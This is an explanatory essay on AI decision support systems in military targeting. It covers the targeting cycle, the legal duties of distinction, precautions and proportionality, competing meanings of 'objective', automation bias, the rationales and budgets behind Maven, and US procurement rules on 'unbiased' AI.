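# AI Decision Support in Military Targeting and the Claim of Objectivity

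## What AI decision support does in targeting, and what "objective" can mean

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and give people assessments, rankings or recommendations. It does not itself release weapons. Armed forces use such systems in maintenance, supply, war games and targeting, which is the work of choosing what to attack and by what means. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace computer decision aids to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from large sets of examples, so they can process photographs, phone calls and written reports that nobody could reduce to a list of rules.

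*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compares AI decision support tools to navigation software, which proposes a route and warns of traffic while the driver steers. Some tools do less than this, and others do much more. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes software that describes (this vehicle is a tank), predicts (the column will reach the river tonight) and recommends (strike the tank with artillery). One system may do all three.

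Sellers, officials and some lawyers describe the output of AI decision support systems as more objective than human judgement. Here, a claim of objectivity is a statement that a system's output is free of human bias, emotion or politics, or that it is purely factual. Whether such a claim is true depends on what the software does at a given point and what the speaker means by "objective".

### One target through the cycle

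The targeting cycle is the sequence in which a force sets aims, finds and checks targets, matches weapons to them, approves and carries out strikes, and assesses the result. Armed forces divide the cycle differently, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six phases. In an invented example, the target is a warehouse at the edge of a town, and the enemy may be assembling attack drones inside.

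In the first phase a commander sets objectives, in this case to stop the enemy's drone attacks. Blanchard and Bruun think meaningful software support for such decisions is still more an aspiration than a reality, although computer war games may influence what commanders aim for. These objectives matter in every later phase because, under Air Force doctrine, no target is important merely because it exists. The warehouse is worth attacking only to the extent that it enables something the commander wants to stop.

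The software does most of its work in the second phase, target development and prioritisation. A vision model goes through satellite pictures and marks the warehouse because lorries come and go at night. Another program combines this with intercepted calls and phone movements, and returns a score of 0.87. That is above the confidence threshold, the score people have chosen as the point above which they treat an output as a positive identification. The program then proposes the warehouse as a possible target, a step called target nomination. According to press accounts, Israel's Lavender system nominates people and its Gospel system nominates buildings. A language model may draft the paragraph that explains why the building qualifies; Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise language models for briefings and draft reports.

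People then vet the target, which means making sure that the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate and current. They check, for example, whether the pictures are from last week or last year and whether the lorries belong to a bakery. Validation is a separate check on whether the target still matters and whether an attack on it would be lawful, and staff are supposed to repeat it until the strike happens or the target is dropped. They enter the warehouse on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list, and rank the remaining targets for the commander.

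Capabilities analysis comes third. For each available weapon, a program can calculate the chance of achieving the desired damage and estimate the harm to neighbouring buildings, then suggest which weapon to pair with the target. The U.S. Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (June 2026) requires targeting specialists in the flying unit to evaluate this pairing for their own aircraft and weapons. They pass any change to the person with authority to engage the target, for validation before the mission.

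In the fourth phase, the commander approves all or part of the list, and staff turn it into orders. Software may propose which aircraft to send where. This is the formal decision, but the warehouse is now one of many entries on the list, and the commander depends on what people and programs concluded about it earlier. In the fifth phase, mission planning and execution, crews check coordinates, software tracks the target and may flag a change, such as a bus that has stopped outside, and a person releases the weapon. In the last phase, assessment, a program compares pictures from before and after the strike, and people judge whether the drone attacks have decreased and report back to the commander.

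In practice, the phases overlap and repeat. In dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that staff identify too late to include in the plan, people may go through the checks in minutes. Some platforms also join the phases. According to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), US forces use the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, to host, manage and even automate their targeting workflows. The phases above come from the 2021 edition of the doctrine, which the Air Force replaced on 1 May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The June instruction keeps the same sequence.

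### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It works only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision support can be used at almost any point. Blanchard and Bruun describe the path from error to harm as direct for autonomous weapons. If the weapon mistakes a bakery for a drone workshop, it attacks the bakery unless something prevents it. With decision support, the path is indirect because a person must first believe the mistake and then act on it.

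The same equipment can fall on either side of this line, depending on how it is switched and what orders its operators have. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages targets that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages them itself.

Suppose an officer receives forty nominations an hour, each with a score and a short text, and has ninety seconds to press a button for each. This is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before a strike can go ahead. Yet if the officer nearly always confirms, the strike follows from the software's output about as surely as it would with an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun speak of "de facto" autonomous weapons in such cases. Holland Michel describes how this can happen when a complex system merges several analyses, each of which once had its own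 human step, into a single output. The user then decides only whether to rely on the system. The ICRC, in its observations on the study, calls the danger a human "rubber stamp". Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, sees the same risk from inside the US military, that operators "increasingly validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

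The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons still matters. A reviewer with time, a second source of information and real authority to refuse can stop a bad strike, while an autonomous weapon in flight may offer no such chance. But a system can be called "decision support" even if its reviewer lacks that time, information or authority.

Official language is also unsettled. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a human initiating actions in current practice and envisions systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

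### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what a force may attack and how. Three of its duties matter most for targeting. Blanchard and Bruun cite the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty, and customary law as the basis for these duties.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. If the warehouse holds flour for the town, nobody may attack it, however high its score.

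Precautions are the feasible steps a force must take to spare civilians. It has to check what the target is, choose weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and call off the attack if the facts change.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. The force must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. A commander who is certain about the drones may still have to refrain from attacking the warehouse because of the flats next door.

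Software may estimate how many people sleep in those flats, and the ICRC accepts that a well-designed system can help commanders meet their legal obligation to assess all the available information. The ICRC adds that someone who relies on a single system's output for a legal assessment is unlikely to have met that obligation. Whether the expected deaths are excessive is a further judgement, which in the ICRC's view only people can make, and they and their commanders are accountable for it.

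### Five meanings of "objective"

Someone who calls a targeting system objective may mean that its output is accurate, or that the system is consistent from case to case, free of personal emotion, politically neutral, or free of value judgements. These meanings are easy to confuse. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a Russian statement that conflates them in one sentence, claiming that AI can eliminate uncertainty, ensure "near-absolute impartiality in political and military decisions" and remove the influence of the human factor altogether.

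"Objective" can mean accurate, meaning that the system's output matches the world. When it reports a drone workshop, there is one. But a high accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a system scores 1,000 buildings, 20 of which are workshops. At the chosen threshold it flags 30 buildings, of which 15 are workshops. It has missed 5 workshops and wrongly flagged 15 other buildings, so it has classified 980 of the 1,000 correctly. That makes it 98 per cent accurate, even though half of the buildings it flagged are not workshops. If the staff raise the threshold, the system might flag only 10 buildings, 9 of them workshops, and miss 11. Which threshold is better depends on how bad it is to bomb a bakery by mistake and how bad it is to leave a workshop running, which cannot be determined from the data.

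A model that is accurate in one place may not be accurate in another. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to identify flooded buildings from overhead pictures of Houston. It would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also object to the promise of eliminating uncertainty. Tossing a coin many times can show that it is fair, but it doesn't help predict the next toss. An enemy unit's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way.

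Consistency means that the system treats like cases alike. Older rule-based software always returns the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) mentions a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Holland Michel points out that systems based on machine learning may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs, so newer tools can be less consistent than older ones, even though people praise computers for their consistency. A consistent system can also be wrong every time. For example, a rule that flags any building with lorries at night would wrongly nominate every bakery that has night deliveries.

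An analyst who lost friends to a drone attack yesterday may see drones in every warehouse today, and a tired analyst may miss the playground beside one. Software has no emotions and does not tire, and Holland Michel lists relief from fatigue, stress and emotional state among the benefits that people see in decision support. But an output free of emotion can still be wrong. If the angry analyst labelled the images used to train the model, the model may repeat that analyst's errors. The angry analyst may also be right that a particular warehouse contains drones.

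Political neutrality means that the output favours no party, government or official line. It matters most where software writes text. For example, a language model might draft the justifications for strikes on two similar buildings and call the armed men in one "militants" and those in the other "local security volunteers", depending on whose side they are on. Even if the coordinates and head counts are accurate in both drafts, the wording favours one side. Neutral wording does not guarantee accuracy either, since a model could use the same terms for everyone and still get the address wrong.

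The last sense, freedom from value judgements, is the most demanding. A measurement of the warehouse roof nearly meets it, but ranking the warehouse above a bridge requires someone to decide what the campaign is for and how much each target contributes to it. Defining what counts as a target also involves a choice. NATO's joint targeting doctrine contains an agreed definition, but the United States has entered a reservation because its own is narrower. A system's ranked list would therefore reflect somebody's priorities even if the system were accurate about every building, consistent, unemotional and indifferent to party politics.

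### Too much trust and too little

A sound recommendation helps only if people give it the right weight. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, for example when an officer follows wrong advice and confirms the warehouse even though an intercepted call is plainly about bread deliveries. The ICRC notes that this tendency may be stronger when the output fits what the user already expects. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. For example, the officer's colleague, annoyed by last week's false alarms, dismisses a correct warning that the building next door is a school.

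A high rate of agreement with the system does not by itself prove automation bias. If 95 of 100 recommendations are sound, an officer who accepts 95 may have accepted exactly those or may have accepted some unsound ones, and we can't tell without knowing which were sound. A claim of objectivity could plausibly lead people to accept too many recommendations, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

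### The evidence and its limits

Public evidence about these systems comes from official texts, contracts, sales material, legal and philosophical argument, experiments, surveys, user testimony, casualty records, rules on human oversight, and the investigation of one strike on a school in Iran. Secrecy limits every kind. The Pentagon still has not released its joint targeting doctrine of April 2026, although it is unclassified, and Bloomberg reports that the only public version dates from 2018. Wood and colleagues concede that some of what they write about military systems is educated guesswork. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it hard, without privileged access, to establish which techniques a system contains or what part it played in a particular use of force. A contract can show what a force bought without showing how often the product errs. Researchers who cannot obtain the fielded software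 have to test people on substitutes. Users can describe their own work but may know little about how the model was trained, and casualty records do not show whether a person or a program first proposed the target.

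## The reasons armed forces give for adopting these systems

Armed forces use strategies, budget requests, speeches and internal orders to explain why they want AI decision support. All of these are also advocacy. An official who needs money from Congress, or who speaks at a supplier's conference, will choose the reasons most likely to persuade, and classified annexes may contain others. The texts therefore show which arguments officials expect to persuade people. They are much weaker evidence that the systems work as claimed, so it is useful to ask what result would support each argument.

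### The stated motives

Modern forces collect more video, satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can review. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said in March 2026, during the US air and missile campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), that AI tools help "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said that Maven shows commanders in one display what they used to look up in eight or nine systems.

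Katrina Manson, who has written a history of Project Maven, the 2017 programme from which the Maven Smart System grew, traces this complaint to Iraq and Afghanistan, before the software existed. Roadside bombs were the main killer of American troops there, yet Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who later ran the project, had to work from analogue records of them. Manson also tells Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the United States had enormous firepower but "couldn't always put it in the right place". Success here would mean that analysts find things they would otherwise have missed, without being overwhelmed by false alarms. The volume of data processed does not measure this. In the warehouse example, a program that goes through every intercepted call is useful if it brings up the one about bread deliveries.

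Speed is the reason American officials stress most. In the January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Officers often call the goal "decision advantage", which Nadibaidze and colleagues explain as processing information quickly enough to act first.

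On that definition, speed matters only relative to how fast the opponent acts. If a missile launcher moves every twenty minutes, cutting the targeting process from three hours to one gains nothing, but cutting it from one hour to fifteen minutes makes a strike possible. Officials tend to cite the number of targets struck instead. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. But under Air Force doctrine, a target matters only for how its loss affects the enemy, so a count of targets cannot show whether the campaign achieved its aims.

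One reason given for adopting these systems is that they save staff. Hegseth speaks of "boundless opportunities to increase efficiency", and a more specific claim is that twenty people with Maven can do the work of two thousand. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* applies that claim to a US Army corps, compared with a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times, applies the same figures to NATO's headquarters. The identical figures suggest one claim repeated rather than two measurements. A fair count would include the people who label the training data, maintain the software and correct its mistakes, and would compare the quality of the work as well as its quantity. It would also track what happens to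 the analysts whom the software frees, because the saving improves the checks on targets if they move to vetting but not if they leave.

Armed forces also cite competition with rivals. Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future", though the unclassified strategy names no competitor. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December 2025 that American AI tools can "achieve decision superiority". Manson reports that advocates also claim AI will deter a war with China or, failing that, win it. This reason is the hardest to test, because a deterred war leaves no record and a rival's purchase of a system shows only that the rival expects an advantage from it. Realistic exercises against a force without the software would provide some evidence.

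The argument from precision is that better information lets a force hit what it means to hit and spare everything else. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the ability to "discern a target from non-target" with high accuracy is key to decision advantage. He gives a military reason for accuracy, whereas the ICRC's reason is compliance with the law. Hegseth's strategy has no passage on protecting civilians, and its stated aim is to make American forces "more lethal and efficient".

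Assessing how well a force protects civilians requires measuring both the harm per strike and the total harm. Suppose software halves the civilian deaths in an average strike but also lets the force carry out three times as many strikes. Total civilian deaths would then rise by 50 percent, even though each strike was more precise. Only casualty records can show whether anything like this has happened.

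The motive closest to the claim of objectivity is relief from tired or emotional human judgement. Hegseth does not mention it anywhere in the strategy, but it appears in the Russian statement that Probasco and colleagues reproduce. American officials come nearest to it when they promise "better" decisions. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, said that AI's most valuable contributions would come from "better and faster decisions". Speed is easy to measure, but "better" might mean more accurate, less angry, or more damaging to the enemy, and Shanahan does not say which in that sentence. To test this rationale properly, researchers would give tired and rested reviewers the same cases, with and without the software, and count their errors against known answers.

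### How the argument differs between countries

The first reasons American officials give are speed and mass. The January strategy mentions objectivity in a paragraph on purchasing, where Hegseth asks for models that give "objectively truthful responses" free of ideological tuning. Objectivity here means political neutrality, and Hegseth does not connect it with identifying the right target. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its budget request for 2027 applies the idea to people's assessment of the software, with officials wanting the means to "objectively evaluate the performance of our AI tools".

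NATO completed the purchase of its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, after a six-month process. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called this "insane by defence standards", because forces typically need years to buy, certify and deploy software. In *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), NCIA, the alliance's communications agency, promises NATO forces the tools to operate "effectively and decisively". The aims that DefenseScoop quotes from the announcement include targeting, planning, faster decisions and a "common" capability for the alliance. A common capability makes particular sense for NATO because its members own different equipment but have to fight from one picture of the battlefield.

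NATO's system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, and is cleared for both exercises and missions. Some NATO officers are more guarded than the press releases. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral Morley said in remarks published by Janes, adding that people need to be careful about how data goes in and comes out. 24 Канал reports that France and Germany worry about dependence on an American company, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported the system. This dispute is about control, so even perfect accuracy would not settle it. Even so, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that NATO views AI as essential for its readiness to fight.

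The available statements for Britain, Ukraine and China are older. Most come from a survey that Nadibaidze and colleagues finished in September 2024, so they provide little evidence of how those governments argue now.

The Royal Navy presented its StormCloud project in 2022 as a way to "enhance missions ranging from warfare operations to humanitarian assistance". Its partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Anduril, a venture-backed defence start-up. In the demonstration, software identified objects on the ground and suggested which weapon should strike which target. A participant called the result the world's most advanced "kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

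Ukraine's reasons come from already fighting an invasion. Its Delta system gives units a shared digital map of the battlefield. Among the other tools in the survey, Kropyva automates artillery calculations, GIS Arta assigns missions to guns, and Griselda processes intelligence to locate Russian positions. Ukrainian officials said that such data analysis helped their army free several cities. The claim is specific enough to check in principle, but it is hard to separate the software's contribution from that of weapons, troops and intelligence from allies. GIS Arta's success could be measured concretely, for example by whether it reduces the time and the number of shells needed to destroy each enemy gun.

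Chinese military writing goes further towards automation. In a 2019 article on the Chinese defence ministry's website, Dong Wei and Gao Kai describe systems that "autonomously carry out the cycle of reconnaissance, identification, strike, and evaluation", which would go beyond decision support. Chinese authors also stress linking decision software and weapons in one network. A state-owned electronics company and the technology firm Baidu set up a joint laboratory for "intelligent command and control". Articles of this kind may express their authors' ambitions rather than describe what units have. Those ambitions concern the speed and coordination of the whole force. The Russian statement differs from all of these because its main emphasis is impartiality.

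### Budgets, careers and suppliers

Stated motives only partly explain why armed forces adopt these systems. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg's reason, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), was to provide "stable funding and resourcing" for a system that commanders need "to fight and win wars". CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services in one network. Feinberg set a deadline of the end of September. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, mentions the order in late November but does not say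 whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By then the office that runs Maven had become the Super Intelligence Office, and spokespersons would not confirm who directed the programme.

The sums have grown quickly. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. A ceiling is the most the government may order, so it does not show what Palantir has received. The budget line for Maven licences and related work shows the trend better. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the Pentagon planned to spend $103 million through it in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. It then asked for more than $2 billion for 2027, almost twenty times the 2025 figure, including over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. It plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in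 each of the four years after that.

Maven still accounts for a small part of the money for military AI. The Department of War's 2027 budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command. Of this, $46 billion would build government-owned computing centres and depends on a separate spending bill. Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, account for $2.3 billion, or about 4 per cent. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in 2026, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so comparing the two totals would exaggerate the growth in AI spending.

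Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, told DefenseScoop that a permanent budget line gives the armed services a signal to organise training and maintenance, which had lagged behind Maven's spread. Probasco also thinks that Maven grew so fast because it had little structure, and that formal status may stifle the innovation that made it popular. A former senior defence official said that if Palantir turns Maven into the main command platform, that would "lock them in for a decade". Another company's software would then have to be good enough to justify the cost of replacing a system that every command depends on.

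Hegseth's strategy also gives commanders a financial reason to use AI. The department is to measure each system's use and its effect on missions, and to base later funding mainly on those figures. Officials will review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. A board that meets monthly can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows adoption. Measuring the effect on missions could in principle reward accuracy, but log-ins are far easier to count than strikes that a careful reviewer stopped. James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said in September that Maven's users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. The increase shows demand for Maven, or at least instructions to use it, but not whether it improved anyone's decisions.

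Officials also have career reasons to support adoption. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink expects every leader to "champion this effort" and "dismantle barriers". If an officer wants a slower vetting procedure, colleagues may see it as a barrier. Stanley led Project Maven, then worked at Amazon Web Services before taking over the Pentagon's AI office in January 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. This experience gives the office a leader who knows the software well, but it also means that a former head of Maven presents the project's results to the public.

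Suppliers have a financial interest in the argument. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, urged Congress in 2024 to give Maven more money. Government contracts helped to double Palantir's share price within a year, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants closer scrutiny of the ties between technology executives and the Trump administration, and points out that Palantir's chairman, the venture investor Peter Thiel, is close to the vice president. The Pentagon is also courting private capital. It wants $20.2 billion for an office that uses loans and guarantees to draw investors into defence supply chains in general, and Hegseth counts the "hundreds of billions" that private firms have invested in AI as an American advantage. Investors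 who have paid for models and software in advance need large customers, and few are larger than the Pentagon. These interests don't make the stated reasons false, but hardly anyone who gives those reasons in public would gain from finding them wrong.

### The case for adoption and the price of speed

At its strongest, the adopters' case is that these systems save staff time on routine work, which they can use to examine a strike more carefully. Suppose an enemy launcher stops under a bridge for twenty minutes, fires at a barracks and drives off. A drone films its arrival, but the analyst on duty has forty other feeds to watch, and staff have to copy the coordinates through several incompatible systems before anyone can act. They spend that time searching, copying and telephoning instead of thinking harder about the strike. Software that spots the launcher and connects the systems gives them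 time to find out who lives beside the bridge. It can also bring up a fact buried in last month's files, such as a clinic that has moved in next door.

Armed forces argue that without AI decision support they would make decisions with less information and leave their own soldiers exposed, while an opponent with faster software would act first. They also say that a person still approves every strike. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Critics accept some of these arguments. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks grants that the argument from competition is "not necessarily wrong" and treats matching an adversary's capabilities as a baseline requirement.

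The essay replies that speed leaves less time for careful checking. A thousand strikes in 24 hours, the widely cited tempo of the war with Iran, leaves roughly 86 seconds for each decision if a single person or team handles them one after another. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each. Outsiders cannot judge whether the review was adequate without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and for how long. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval may become "a mere formality".

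Whether speed reduces checking depends on how a force uses the hours it saves. For example, ten analysts working eight hours each can handle 20 targets a day if each target takes three hours to find and one hour to vet. If software cuts the search to six minutes, they can vet each of those 20 targets for almost four hours, or keep the one-hour check and handle 72. But if the commander asks for 400, each target gets twelve minutes in all, of which six are for vetting. The analysts can therefore handle up to 72 targets a day without shortening the original check, but every target beyond that leaves less time for vetting. Hegseth's measures of cycle time and usage push a force towards the larger numbers because no one earns credit under them for longer checks.

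Some judgements are also hard to speed up. In British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser asks whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser asks "should we?" War on the Rocks gives the example of an enemy commander in a compound near a site of great cultural importance. The commander has been reliably identified and the expected civilian harm is within legal limits, but the commander is in secret talks about a ceasefire and is about to leave for an unknown destination. Faster intelligence helps to establish where the commander is, but it does not settle whether killing the commander is worth ending the talks. Staff who have to make that judgement forty times an hour will probably stop considering the question.

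The essay proposes using AI in the review as well. A second system would argue against each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, retrieve similar past cases and warn of trouble with allies. This could catch errors that a hurried person would miss. The essay also raises two difficulties. Questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and software that sorts the options in advance determines which ones a commander sees. In addition, the two systems may make the same mistake if they draw on the same records. For example, if an old database still lists the clinic by the bridge as a barracks, both the system that nominates the building and the one that reviews it may wrongly treat it as a barracks.

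## Claims of objectivity in purchasing rules, contracts and sales material

American officials first made objectivity a condition for buying AI in July 2025, in a rule about chatbots written with political bias in mind. A test for political bias would not catch the error if an old database still listed a clinic as a barracks. The condition reached the military's AI strategy less than six months later. By then officials had attached it to several demands, including true answers, no progressive slant and, in the same paragraph of the strategy, no limits on lawful military use.

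### From "woke AI" to a condition of purchase

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It applies to large language models, which write text in answer to users' requests. Trump argues that building ideological biases or social agendas into a model can distort "the quality and accuracy of the output". The order mainly targets diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad label for efforts to counter discrimination and widen representation. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying more bluntly that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

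The order gives three examples. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third produced text saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The Founding Fathers example supports Trump's argument well. Historians know what these men looked like, so a developer who tuned the model to produce diverse pictures made it less accurate. Similarly, a language model trained to avoid associating a particular group with violence might leave a real attack out of an intelligence summary, and the analyst might never learn of it. The government is also entitled to choose what it buys, and Trump writes that it should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But the other two examples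 describe different faults. A model that produces pictures celebrating one group but not another treats similar requests differently, even if every picture is accurate. The answer about the apocalypse is a moral judgement, which nobody can check against a factual record.

Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Trump does not define objectivity, but the terms listed with it suggest something close to accuracy. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for those judgements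 or can readily see them. A vendor can show its judgements by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user types a question. A politically slanted model could therefore comply if its vendor disclosed the slant.

The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is probably the most useful part of the order for targeting. An analyst needs to know that the pictures of a warehouse are five months old, or that two sources disagree about who owns the lorries outside. The neutrality principle helps less because it covers only what developers intend, and labelling mistakes in the training data can make a model wrong without anyone encoding an ideology. Trump also includes "unconscious bias" among the DEI concepts that make models unreliable. Targeting staff have good reason to look for unintended bias, such as a model raising more false alarms in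 one ethnic group's neighbourhoods. The order does not forbid them to count such errors, but vendors might now hesitate to advertise the results.

### What vendors have to disclose

On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, head of the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. In it, he tells agencies how to write the order into contracts (Vought, 2025).

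An agency that wants to buy a language model must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

If their planned use requires more information, agencies can ask what the developer did in training to keep answers factual, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling contradictory information, which outputs the filters block, and whether any training took place outside the United States. They can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example of such a test is a set of prompt pairs on political topics. A tester might request one speech for a tax cut and one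 against it, then compare their length, tone and quality of argument.

Most of this information comes from the vendor. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, asking for a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The agency therefore receives a description of the model and cannot examine its inner workings. It may learn even less when one company sells another's model inside a larger platform. Agencies must still request the information, but Vought concedes that what they receive depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate.

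The contract must make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that an agency can terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor then also pays for removing the model.

These requirements do not bind the systems that matter most for targeting, because Vought's memorandum exempts national security systems. By law, these include systems used for intelligence work, command and control of forces, and equipment integral to a weapon. The Maven Smart System almost certainly meets that definition. The memorandum encourages agencies to apply its terms to such systems where practicable, but it does not require contracting officers to request information or vendors to provide it. A chatbot that drafts letters at the Pentagon is therefore subject to a firmer rule than a program that nominates targets. The memorandum also expires after two years unless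 the budget office extends it.

In a footnote to the memorandum, Vought expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The same should hold for a tool that summarises what is known about a building.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after the budget office's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that list the documents purchasing staff should request and provide wording for the contract. Compliance with Trump's order is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a purchase. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the rules also cover subcontractors, and a contractor has 15 business days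 to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. This process may improve a product over time, but it cannot protect a particular building in dynamic targeting, when staff may have only minutes for their checks.

Neither Harper nor MeriTalk mentions a minimum score for models or reports whether the Pentagon will use the templates for national security systems. Lyskawa (2026) writes in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the language is so broad that officials could apply it unevenly, which could deter smaller firms from bidding.

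### The order for objectivity benchmarks

Hegseth went further in the Department of War's January strategy, in a paragraph on what "responsible AI" should mean. He rejected ideological tuning and required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

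A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Hegseth does not define objectivity, so the office must decide what counts as objective before it can write a benchmark for it. He may mean political neutrality, given the sentence about ideological tuning, or accuracy, given the demand for truthful responses.

Mark Dalton directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. In the institute's *Tech leader*, Dalton agrees that military AI needs factually accurate outputs but objects that the objectivity requirement "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning". Dalton asks: "What does objectivity mean when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities?" Staff can eventually find out whether a building contained drones, but its rank on the target list is a value judgement. Dalton also thinks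 the 90-day deadline is unrealistic for such a hard problem.

Consistent with that last point, there is still no public record of the benchmarks almost eight months after the deadline. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office missed the deadline or wrote the benchmarks and kept them secret. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, repeats that the strategy emphasises objectivity as a primary criterion.

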